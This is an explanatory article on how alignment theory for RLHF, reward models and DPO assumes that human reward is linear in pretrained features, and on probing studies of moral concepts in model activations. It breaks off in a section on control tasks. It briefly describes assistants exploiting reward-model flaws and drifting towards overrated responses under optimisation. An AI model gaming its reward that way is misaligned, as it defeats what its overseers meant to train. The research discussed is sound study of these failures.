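# How alignment guarantees depend on the quality of pretrained features

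## What does it mean to read human values from a model's features?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with what people want and value. Nobody can write those values down as a formula, so researchers usually collect human judgements, such as which of two answers a person prefers, and fit a function that predicts them. The function's inputs are usually features, which are numbers that a language model computes from the text. In many theorems and experiments, the function is just a weighted sum of these features. Whether a weighted sum is good enough depends on which features the model learned to compute during pretraining, before the judgements were used. Any mathematical guarantee about the result therefore depends on those features too.

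### From text to features

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. The objective contains no term for right and wrong. If the resulting base model computes something about cruelty or fairness, it does so because that helped predict what people write.

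Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes the computation as a running sum. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds two updates to it. One update comes from an attention step, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the other from an MLP step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vectors between input and output are called hidden states, or activations. Because attention carries information forward, the vector at the last token can reflect the whole text before it.

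The feature map φ is the rule that takes a text to such a vector. For a prompt x and a response y, φ(x, y) is typically the hidden state at the final token, and its entries are the features. (Interpretability researchers often use "feature" for a single concept, such as "this text is a question", or for the pattern of activation that encodes it. Here the word means the vector and its entries, and the other thing is a concept.)

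Reading values from a model's features requires choosing which layer to read. Reward models, described below, usually use the last one. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) found that experiments tend to get their clearest linear readings from middle layers, while the theory of why linear structure arises is mostly about the last layer. The survey lists this mismatch as an open problem.

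### What researchers build on the features

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that takes features as input. A researcher might run a few thousand sentences through a model, store the feature vector φ for each, and fit weights w and an offset b so that w·φ + b is high for sentences that people labelled acceptable and low for the others. The language model's weights stay fixed. If the probe also predicts the labels of sentences outside its training set, the label is linearly decodable. Accuracy alone can be misleading because a flexible probe may fit almost anything, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the probe again with random labels and reporting the difference in accuracy.

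A reward model gives each response a score, and developers then train an assistant to produce responses that score highly. The cheapest kind keeps the features frozen and fits only a linear head, a weight vector θ with

r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y).

*Reusing Embeddings* (2025) argues that training reward models on such vectors is practical because it takes far less compute than training a whole language model for the purpose. Some heads on frozen features are slightly more complex. *OR Else* (2026) describes a head with one hidden layer and about a million weights, on top of a frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B whose feature vector has 2,048 entries. After training on 8,000 comparisons, the head ranked 60–61% of its own training pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. That is a poor score, but the base model is tiny and heavily compressed, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

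Developers can also fine-tune the whole network. *CRISP* (2026), a project on culturally appropriate responses, added a randomly initialised linear head to each of two Qwen3 models and trained all the weights together. The output is still a weighted sum of the final hidden state, but training has changed the hidden state too, so a good result doesn't show how much pretraining contributed. Reward models with frozen networks and those with fine-tuned networks are easy to confuse because the formula θ·φ describes both.

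### Learning from comparisons

Two people who agree on which answer is better may still give it different marks out of ten. Reward models therefore usually learn from pairwise comparisons: a person sees two responses to one prompt and picks one. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the standard link between picks and scores, the Bradley-Terry model. Each response i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and

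P(i preferred to j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

Writing each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), turns this into

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

So if one response's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the probability of preferring it is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Equivalently, the log-odds of the preference equal the difference in reward.

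Training picks the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The penalty for each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the actual choice. This penalty is 0.69 when the two responses score equally, 0.31 when the chosen response scores 1 higher, and 1.31 when it scores 1 lower.

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, and any term that depends only on the prompt cancels, because both responses answer the same prompt. With a linear head, the difference is θ·(φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)), so learning the reward amounts to ordinary logistic regression on differences between feature vectors.

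### What stands in for "human values"

All of these methods measure values indirectly. Some studies use labels on sentences or actions. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), for instance, survey participants rated each action on a slider from −10 (very morally wrong) to +10 (very morally virtuous). Reward models use choices between responses. Other studies use social surveys. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 language models and converted their answers into a profile over psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values.

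Each of these is a proxy for human values, and each fails in a different way. Labels test whether a person or model can recognise that an act counts as unfair, but *STONIC* (2026), a paper on measuring value profiles in language models, warns that recognising a value is not the same as preferring it. Questionnaires are used to infer a person's priorities from answers to set items. Choices come closest to what a developer needs, but they measure preferences, which may not be the same as values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls defining values as preferences "preferentist" and points to antisocial preferences, preferences that change, and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that current training methods treat preferences as uniform across people and fixed over time. A probe that does well on morality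 labels may therefore not predict which response people would choose, so that needs a separate test.

### Present, linearly decodable, used

"The model's features contain human values" can mean at least three things.

- Information is **present** if some function, however complicated, recovers it from the features.
- It is **linearly decodable** if a weighted sum recovers it, on examples outside the training set.
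- The model **uses** it if the model's own later computation depends on it, so that altering the information alters the output.

A toy example with two features shows how the first differs from the second. Let φ₁ be +1 if the user asked for frank criticism and −1 if the user asked for comfort. Let φ₂ be +1 if the response is blunt and −1 if it is gentle. People like the response when its tone fits the request.

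| Request (φ₁) | Tone (φ₂) | Do people like it? |
|---|---|---|
| criticism (+1) | blunt (+1) | yes |
| comfort (−1) | gentle (−1) | yes |
| criticism (+1) | gentle (−1) | no |
| comfort (−1) | blunt (+1) | no |

The two features fully determine which cases are liked, since their product separates the liked cases from the disliked ones. But no score of the form θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + b can rank both liked cases above both disliked ones. The features cancel within each pair, so the two liked scores and the two disliked scores have the same sum, 2b. The best linear classifier gets three of the four cases right.

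A linear head does even worse on comparisons. Both responses answer the same request, so φ₁ cancels and the gap between the blunt and gentle scores is 2θ₂, whatever the user wanted. The head must therefore score the blunt response higher for every request, or the gentle one higher for every request. If the two kinds of request are equally common, it is right half the time, and more data will not help. If we add a third feature, φ₃ = φ₁φ₂, a head with all its weight on φ₃ gets every case right, even though people's values are the same as before.

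Lee and colleagues recount a similar result from a well-known experiment on a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A stone's colour depends on who owns it and whose turn it is, just as liking depends on tone and request in the table.

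Linear decoding also requires more dimensions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, consider hidden states that are sums of concept directions, with at most k concepts active in any one text. The number of dimensions needed to recover every concept grows roughly in proportion to k if the decoder can be any function, but nearly as k² if it must be linear. With a linear decoder, doubling k therefore requires almost four times as many dimensions, rather than about twice as many.

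Finding information in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it, because later steps may not pick it up. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, trained a linear probe only on trials where the model had given a wrong answer. In one condition, the probe recovered the right answer from the final layer 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) intervened on the model instead. They took a truthfulness probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and told the model to judge factual statements deceptively. They then split its hidden state into thousands of component directions and removed some of them. Removing 16 directions that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing a larger shared set of 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing an equally small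 set that stood out only in the probe flipped 6%, and removing random directions flipped 1%. In a stricter check, they chose the directions on one half of the statements and removed them on the other. Shared directions then flipped 12% of answers, and probe-only directions flipped 8.5%. The probe-only directions therefore have some effect, but they are a poor guide to what drives the answer in this one model and task.

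A reward model doesn't require the third claim to be true, because the head can exploit a decodable signal even if the base model never does. Conclusions about how the model itself will behave depend on that claim, and Barez and colleagues list "evaluating alignment or safety" among the inappropriate uses of probing results. Even if all three claims are true, a reading may not stay correct under optimisation. Once a developer trains an assistant to maximise a head's score, the assistant's responses drift towards whatever scores highly, including kinds of text that nobody labelled.

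### The assumption that values are linear

The underlying idea is the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. Projecting a hidden state onto that direction should then measure the concept, and adding the direction should change the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong version covers every concept and has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. The weak version covers only some concepts and has a good deal of support, for sentiment, truthfulness and refusal among others. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since any failure can be dismissed as a concept it doesn't cover. They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, concept and dataset. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs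 a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, because a probe's weights and a direction added to a hidden state are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems fair as of 2026. The hypothesis does not justify assuming that moral judgement or human preference is linear in any given model's features.

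Some alignment theory assumes that human reward is a weighted sum of a model's features. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) assumes that the true reward equals θ·φ exactly, for a known and fixed φ. In a language model, φ is usually the pretrained network with its last layer removed. From this assumption, the paper proves how fast the learned weights approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate. The proof accounts for noise and sample size, but it leaves the hard part, finding features in which human reward is a weighted sum, to pretraining, whose objective was next-token prediction. In the toy case, the assumption is false with two features and true with three, and a developer cannot use the theorem to find out which situation they are in. The central question is whether pretraining produces such features,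 and how much of the guarantee still holds if it produces them only approximately. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge in a footnote that reward training can change φ in InstructGPT, the OpenAI system they take as their example, and that they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis.

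## Which alignment guarantees assume that reward is linear in fixed features?

Many of the mathematical guarantees for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) assume that reward is linear in fixed features. As described above, RLHF fits a reward model and then trains an assistant against it. Theorists call the assistant a policy, meaning a rule that picks a response for each prompt. The 2023 analysis by Zhu and colleagues is a common reference for how well RLHF works with limited data, and several later papers cite it when they assume linear reward. Its proofs are short enough that readers can see which steps need the assumption.

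### The assumption and the data

Under Assumption 2.1 in the paper, often called linear realizability, the true reward is θ*·φ(x, y), where the learner knows the features φ but not the weights θ*. Feature vectors and θ* have bounded length, so the rewards of any two responses differ by at most some constant M.

Linearity alone is a weak condition, because if one of the features were the true reward, θ* would put all its weight there, however complicated human preferences are. Fixing φ before collecting any comparisons is the stronger assumption. OpenAI didn't keep φ fixed for InstructGPT, so the theorem describes a simplified version of the procedure that motivated it.

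Prompts are drawn from a fixed distribution. Each comes with two responses, and a person chooses between the responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. All n comparisons are collected before learning starts. The learner then computes the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, the weight vector that makes the observed choices most probable.

### How fast the learned weights improve

With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate satisfies

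‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features and C does not depend on d or n. The subscript Σ specifies how to measure the error. For comparison i, let zᵢ be the feature vector of one response minus that of the other. The matrix Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the dataset. If e = θ̂ − θ* is the error in the weights, then

‖e‖_Σ² = eᵀΣe = the average of (e·zᵢ)².

Each e·zᵢ is the error in the predicted reward gap between the two responses in comparison i. The Σ-norm is therefore the root-mean-square error in predicted gaps over the comparisons people made. If one feature measures length and the two responses in every pair are equally long, the learned weight on length could be badly wrong without adding to this error.

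For a feature vector with 2,048 entries, as in Llama-3.2-1B, and 100,000 comparisons, √(d/n) is about 0.14. The confidence level hardly matters, since δ = 0.05 adds only 3 to the 2,048. Halving the error takes four times as much data. Taken at face value, an error of 0.14 is small because it would turn a 50% preference into about 53.5%.

The real bound is much looser, because C includes a factor of 1/γ. The proof gives 1/γ = 2 + exp(M) + exp(−M), where M is the maximum gap, although the lemma itself has a smaller exponent. This factor is about 5 if M is 1, 22 if M is 3, and 22,000 if M is 10. It grows because people almost always choose the better of two very unequal responses, so it is hard to infer the size of the gap from their choices. With M = 3, the 0.14 becomes about 3.2, which is more than the largest gap the theory allows. The formula is therefore useful for understanding how error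 scales with d and n, but a developer can't use it to calculate an error bar.

The 0.14 also doesn't include the distance between the true reward and its best linear approximation, because Assumption 2.1 sets that distance to zero. The proof relies on this assumption to make the gaps between people's choices and the model's predictions at θ* random with mean zero, so that their average shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. If no θ gives the right probabilities, part of the gap is systematic and more comparisons will not remove it, so bounds for that case need an extra error term.

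### An accurate fit that picks a bad response

A small Σ-norm error doesn't guarantee a good assistant. Zhu and colleagues prove this with one prompt, four possible responses and two features that matter. The true weights are −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every response and serves only a technical purpose.)

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | True reward | Learned reward after one unlucky choice |
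|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The dataset compares A with B n − 1 times, and B with C once. A and B differ only in feature 2, so a large n fixes the estimate of its weight at about 0.1. B and C differ only in feature 1, so the estimate of its weight depends on a single choice. C is better than B by 1, but under the Bradley-Terry model the person picks B 27% of the time. When that happens, maximum likelihood makes the weight on feature 1 as large as the length limit allows, about 1.36 when n is large, as in the last column. The policy then chooses A, which is worse than D by 1.0.

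More data doesn't help, because it only adds comparisons between A and B. By the theorem, the expected regret is at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons n above 1. One step of the proof uses n > 500, but the maximum-likelihood policy also failed in the paper's simulations of the example with 10 to 500 comparisons.

The reward model would look excellent by the earlier measure. With 10,000 comparisons, the weight on feature 1 is wrong by 2.36, but the mistake affects only one comparison, so it contributes 2.36/√10,000 ≈ 0.024 to the root-mean-square error. A developer who checked the model on similar comparisons would almost never see a problem.

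### Coverage and pessimism

The dataset lacks coverage of feature 1. The paper measures coverage with √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), where u is a feature vector. This quantity, which could be called an uncertainty factor, is large when the comparisons rarely vary in the direction of u. With n = 10,000 in the example, the factor is about 100 for A and B, about 1 for D and 0 for C.

The remedy is pessimism, which means judging each policy by the worst reward that the data leave plausible. The algorithm works as follows.

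1. Collect every weight vector within distance f of θ̂ in the Σ-norm, where f is the error bound above. With probability at least 1 − δ, this set contains θ*.
2. Score each policy by the lowest reward that any weight vector in the set gives it. If u is the average feature vector of the policy's responses, this score works out as θ̂·u − f·√(uᵀΣ⁻¹u), the ordinary estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty.
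3. Choose the policy with the highest score.

In the example, f shrinks like 1/√n while the uncertainty factor of A and B grows like √n. The penalty on those two responses therefore does not shrink, but the penalty on D goes to zero. The pessimistic policy's regret falls like 1/√n.

The general theorem bounds the pessimistic policy's regret by 2f times the best policy's uncertainty factor. The proof combines three facts. The chosen policy is at least as good as its pessimistic score, because θ* is in the set. Its score is at least as high as the best policy's score, because the algorithm maximises the score. And the best policy's score falls below its true value by at most 2f times its uncertainty factor. So the data need to cover what the best policy does, but not everything a bad policy might do. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the chosen policy can still be compared with any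 other policy, using that policy's factor in the same bound.

The paper also shows that the rate is about as good as possible. When the uncertainty factor is at most Λ, every algorithm will, on some linear problem, have regret of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n).

The factor can be infinite because of a feature that is irrelevant to the choice. For example, if two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparisons between them never vary in the first feature, so the factor is infinite. Subtracting a reference vector such as (1, 0) from both feature vectors leaves the ranking unchanged and brings the factor down to at most 1. The paper suggests using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

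Pessimism protects against a shortage of data but not against missing features, because the proof assumes that θ* is in the set, and if reward isn't linear in φ, no such θ* exists. In the toy case of blunt and gentle responses, every head in the set gives the same tone the higher reward for all requests, so the worst case is taken over a set that excludes the true reward.

For a neural network with trainable features, nobody can compute the confidence set exactly. Zhu and colleagues describe the usual practice of keeping the assistant close to the original model as a rough substitute, since the data cover the original model's outputs. They extend the linear results to rankings of several responses, to tasks with many steps and to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. An appendix allows a nonlinear reward function, provided some setting of its parameters gives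 the true reward exactly, but the error bound includes a curvature term that remains even with unlimited data. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove this term and how to build a valid confidence set when φ changes slowly during training.

### Later theories that keep the assumption

The assumption is still common in 2026. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, object that data rarely satisfy the coverage conditions of earlier work when φ has many dimensions. They replace those conditions but keep the reward linear in a fixed φ. Their learner also sees the true reward of each response, rather than having to infer it from human comparisons. If the prompts cover every feature direction and there are enough of them, training recovers θ* exactly.

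For the more realistic case, the paper assumes that the part of any feature vector outside the directions seen in training shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of prompts. The regret then falls roughly as 1/√n, with no explicit dependence on d. This improves on √(d/n), but the constant depends on how unevenly the features vary, and the simulations use only 24 and 32 dimensions. The guarantee for stochastic gradient ascent, the method closest to practice, needs about n⁴ steps to match this rate, which is a trillion steps for 1,000 prompts. The paper also assumes that the feature vectors of all responses to a prompt are linearly independent, but at most d vectors can be independent in d dimensions, and a language model can produce far more than d responses.

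Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) use the assumption to justify a penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They noticed that responses that exploit flaws in the reward model tend to be outliers in its internal features, so they penalise the assistant for moving far from the starting model's feature distribution. In an appendix, they assume that reward is linear in the features of a fixed encoder, that these features have mean zero, and that the compared responses are sampled independently from the starting model. Σ is then proportional to the covariance of the starting model's features, and their penalty matches the pessimism penalty above.

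The reward model they used has a nonlinear head, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply to it. The method still worked in their tests. With GPT-4 as judge, a Llama-2-7B assistant with the penalty beat one without it in 39% of comparisons on harmlessness prompts and lost in 16%, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts the difference was small, 28% to 24%. The linear theory explains why a penalty might help, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

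The assumption also appears in online RLHF, where the learner keeps collecting comparisons on its own latest responses. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists "Linear Realizability" with a known feature map among its formal assumptions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a guarantee under linear function approximation for the VPO algorithm, which in each round samples two answers from the current policy, collects a preference between them and updates. Its total regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average regret per round falls roughly as 1/√T. New comparisons can fill gaps in coverage because they give feedback on responses the learner has started to favour, but they can't supply a missing feature, so they wouldn't help in the toy case.

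Coverage conditions also persist, sometimes in a stronger form. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) requires the data to vary by at least a minimum amount in every feature direction, and acknowledges that this may be too restrictive for RLHF in general. Other work keeps φ fixed and adds structure. Theories of sparse preferences assume that most entries of θ* are zero, and linear social choice gives each person a separate θ.

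### Larger classes still have to contain the truth

Some theories don't assume linearity. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) let the learner choose from a finite class of reward functions of any form, and standard arguments extend this to infinite classes. They also treat a more general case with no reward function, in which the learner directly models how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Both versions assume realizability, meaning that the true function is one of the candidates.

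This assumption is easier to satisfy than linear realizability. A linear head on frozen features can be exactly right only if the reward is linearly decodable from them, whereas a flexible head only needs the features to contain the relevant information. In the toy case, a class that includes products of features contains the true reward even though the linear class doesn't. The larger class requires only modestly more data, because the sample size in these bounds grows with log N. But if the frozen features discard something people care about, no head can recover it, and the enlarged class is still misspecified.

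Wu and colleagues also qualify the case for pessimism. They study an objective that subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty of strength 1/η, the best policy makes each response between exp(−η) and exp(η) times as likely as the reference model does, or between 0.37 and 2.7 times for η = 1. This limits how much the policy can favor an overrated response, and Wu and colleagues prove that following the plain maximum-likelihood estimate is good enough.

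This doesn't contradict the four-response example, in which the policy has no such penalty and puts all its probability on A. Weakening the penalty lets the policy improve more on the reference model, but the guarantee then requires many more comparisons. In the version with a fixed dataset, the required number contains the factor 6η·exp(2η + 1), where a larger η means a weaker penalty. This factor is about 120 for η = 1 and 1.8 million for η = 5. The experiments are small simulations with linear features and six actions, so they don't test the claim about general classes.

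### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the assistant on the comparisons directly. It may seem to avoid assumptions about reward, but it makes a parallel one about the policy. The method starts from a result that Li and colleagues credit to Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 paper on DPO. If π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the KL penalty, the best policy for a reward r is

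π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β·log Z(x).

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Every policy therefore has an implicit reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. DPO puts this reward into the Bradley-Terry model and trains the policy to maximize the probability of the observed human choices.

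The set of policies that the network can represent therefore determines which rewards DPO can learn. If the only available policies have the form π_ref·exp(θ·φ/β), rescaled to sum to 1, then the implicit reward is θ·φ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and DPO's assumption is exactly linear realizability. Li and colleagues use this class with β = 1. A full language model can represent many more policies, but not necessarily the right one. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which concerns pass/fail rewards rather than DPO, points to cases where a simple pass/fail check defines a target distribution that no model generating text token by token can match.

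*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) analyses DPO when its policy class cannot represent the true reward. DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true one, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data, so the result depends on which comparisons the developer collected. Suppose 70% of the comparisons come from users who want blunt criticism, 30% come from users who want comfort, and the policy class can only favour one tone for everyone. The best fit gives blunt responses an implicit reward advantage of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that uses both tones equally, the trained assistant is blunt 99.98% of the time, including with users who asked for comfort. If 70% of the actual users want comfort and the rest want blunt criticism, users overall like about 30% of its responses, compared with 50% before training.

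The DPO paper proves that such failures are possible in general: the trained policy can reverse preferences, or earn a lower average reward than the base model. The paper claims that two-stage RLHF, by contrast, can never lower the average reward, but this requires an accurate reward model. In Zhu's four-response example, choosing at random earns −0.45 on average, while the policy that follows the learned reward after the unlucky choice earns −0.9.

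### Why theorists keep assuming it

Linear realizability lets theorists study statistical questions separately from the choice of representation. By assuming that φ is correct, they can determine precisely how many comparisons are enough, which ones to collect and whether caution helps. With a general neural network, even the number of comparisons needed is hard to determine, as the leftover curvature term in the appendix by Zhu and colleagues shows.

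*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) adds a practical defence of the linearity assumption. Developers sometimes train only the head of a reward model, and for that design the paper calls linear reward a "natural approximation that connects the practical pipeline to a tractable theory". This describes the training procedure fairly, since a linear head guarantees that the learned reward is linear in φ, but it doesn't show that the true reward is linear. Realizability is a claim about human preferences, which the choice of architecture doesn't affect.

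The defence is strongest for negative results. The four-response example satisfies every assumption about features and maximum likelihood still fails on it, so good features alone can't make that method safe. Positive results, however, hold only where φ is good enough, and Li and colleagues warn that using their bounds in safety-critical settings without allowing for misspecification could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

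## Can moral judgements be read linearly from a model's activations?

Nobody can check linear realizability directly, because the true reward is unknown. Moral judgements are easier to test with linear probes on labelled sentences, and most such probes succeed. How these results bear on the theorems depends on what the labels distinguish and whether a probe could score as well by detecting something simpler than moral judgement.

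### Two early results

Schramowski and colleagues (2022), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases of What Is Right and Wrong to Do*, proposed that a language model's embedding space has a "moral direction". They put good and bad actions into question templates ("Should I …?") and used Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT that turns a sentence into a single vector, to embed the questions. The moral direction is the first principal component of the resulting vectors, the direction along which they vary most. A new phrase's moral score is its projection onto that direction. These scores correlated with people's ratings in a survey. The paper reported this agreement as a correlation rather than an accuracy, and a correlation over actions as different as smiling and murder can be high even if the scores misorder the actions in between.

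*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings* (Freire et al., 2024) tested OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 on the utilitarianism task from ETHICS, a collection of moral benchmarks. Each item is a pair of short scenarios, and the task is to pick the one that is more pleasant for the person in it. The first principal component of the model's embeddings ordered 73.9% of pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. BERT-large, fine-tuned on ETHICS itself, scored 74.6%.

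This test has the same form as a linear reward. The principal component corresponds to θ, and the difference between two scores determines how each pair is ranked. But it ranks about one pair in four wrongly, and pleasantness is only one moral consideration. BERT-large dates from 2018, so matching it is a modest result.

### Probes for separate moral concerns

More recent work divides morality into parts, usually with Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into psychological "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) trained one linear probe per foundation on OLMo-2 1B, a small open base model. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences and tested on another 8, all written by another language model. In each pair, one sentence raised the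 moral concern and the other was neutral but similar in length, syntax and topic.

All six probes reached 100% accuracy at their best layer. With 16 test sentences, a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%, so the paper takes these scores to mean "easily decodable" and doesn't treat them as exact figures.

The angles between the six probes' weight vectors are more informative. Their cosines averaged 0.26, an angle of about 75 degrees. The average would be close to 1 if the model had a single detector for "this is about morality", and close to 0 if the foundations had nothing in common. Six probes for non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, averaged 0.013 under the same procedure. The moral directions are therefore distinct but share a component.

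That component might represent emotion rather than morality, because sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also emotionally charged. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and leaves controlling for it to later work.

Pretraining alone produces this structure quickly, before the model has seen any preference data. At the start of OLMo-2's training, the probes averaged 51%, which is about chance. Of the 36,000 steps that the study followed, it took 1,000 for the average to reach 73% and 5,000 for it to reach 97%.

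The labels, however, mark whether a sentence has moral content, not whether what it describes is right or wrong. Sentences about kindness and cruelty can both be labelled "care", but a reward model must score them differently to be useful.

Reblitz-Richardson also computed principal components from the differences within each pair, but the first one explained only 8–11% of the variance and classified poorly. Grouping the moral sentences by their activations, without labels, barely recovered the foundations either. Schramowski and Freire's method probably works best on texts that vary mainly in goodness or pleasantness. In more varied text, other differences are larger, so finding the moral direction requires labels.

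### Do the directions carry over to other text?

A linear reward needs one θ that works on every input, so a probe that works only on sentences like its training data isn't enough. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions built from short scenarios also work on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. They used about 200 scenarios per foundation and computed each direction by subtracting the average activation for a contrast group, such as breaches of social convention, from the average for the foundation. They then projected the posts onto each direction.

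In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, posts about care scored well above non-moral posts. The distance between the two distributions of scores was 1.71, compared with 0.90 for sanctity, the next best. Posts about fairness separated only weakly from non-moral posts, and at some layers they scored lower. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the fairness direction did separate the two groups. Both models are instruction-tuned, so these results don't show what pretraining alone contributed.

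Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, tested transfer across a larger gap, from abstract descriptions of a value to concrete events. They studied ten values, including equality, courage, curiosity and rest, in six open models. For each value, they collected 400 relevant and 400 irrelevant sentences, had a language model explain each one, and had GPT-4o score every word of the explanation from 0 to 6 for relevance to the value. They then trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the activations.

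The researchers ran each probe on texts about its own value and on texts about the other nine values. In all six models, the probes scored texts about their own value higher on average. This held for descriptions like those in training, for stories about events, and for written reasoning about a decision. One text about curiosity describes children who find a hidden diary and spend hours deciphering it, but never uses the word "curiosity".

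The comparison with mismatched texts is a strength, because a general detector of moral or emotional language would score all ten kinds of text alike. But the training sentences had to contain the name of the value, and GPT-4o supplied the labels, so the probes recover which words GPT-4o associates with courage. Three other language models rated the event stories similarly, but this doesn't show that people would agree.

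Even when a direction carries over, it may not be the only one that does. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the foundation directions a second time, in OLMo-2 7B, from a separate set of scenarios that psychologists had validated. The cosine between the two versions of each direction was only 0.07 to 0.21, which is higher than chance would give in 4,096 dimensions but far too low for them to be the same direction. Much of the gap may be noise, since the second set had just five scenarios per foundation. The method also affects the result. In OLMo-2 1B, two ways of computing a direction from the same sentences gave cosines of about 0.7. With thousands of dimensions and a few dozen examples, many weight vectors fit the labels equally well but can give different results on other inputs.

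### When 96.7% is four items better than guessing

A probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with the accuracy of a rule that ignores the activations. The simplest such rule always predicts the more common label, and its accuracy is called the majority baseline.

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) report both numbers in *GYROval*. Their benchmark presents everyday situations with two defensible options, which express obedience or emancipation on one axis and sacred or secular values on the other. They trained probes on four open models with 60 items per axis. The labels appear to be each model's own choices. The table converts their percentages into item counts.

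| Model | Obedient–emancipative: probe / baseline | Sacred–secular: probe / baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 58 / 54 | 56 / 38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41 / 31 | 43 / 33 |
| A-vibe | 47 / 33 | 43 / 31 |
| T-lite | 57 / 38 | 56 / 32 |

The highest accuracy, 96.7% for Gemma on the first axis, is among the weakest evidence here. Gemma chose the same kind of option on 54 of the 60 items, so always predicting that kind of option scores 90.0%, and the probe gets four more items right. With a true accuracy of 90%, a score on 60 items varies by about 4 percentage points by chance. The researchers also picked the best of Gemma's 42 layers on the same items they used to report accuracy, which favours layers that happened to score well on those items. T-lite's 93.3% on the second axis is much stronger evidence, because the baseline there is 53.3%.

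Didenko and colleagues set aside 40 control items, on which all the models agreed, but never extracted activations for them. Their study therefore can't show whether the probes track values or some other property of the items. If the labels are the models' own choices, even a perfect probe would predict the model's answer, which may differ from what people think is right.

### Control tasks

A probe can beat the majority baseline by memorising words. If "murder" always appears in sentences labelled bad, the probe only needs to recognise that word to label those sentences correctly. The random-label check that Barez and colleagues recommend guards against this. Hewitt and Liang introduced it in 2019 as "control tasks". *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) uses these tasks.

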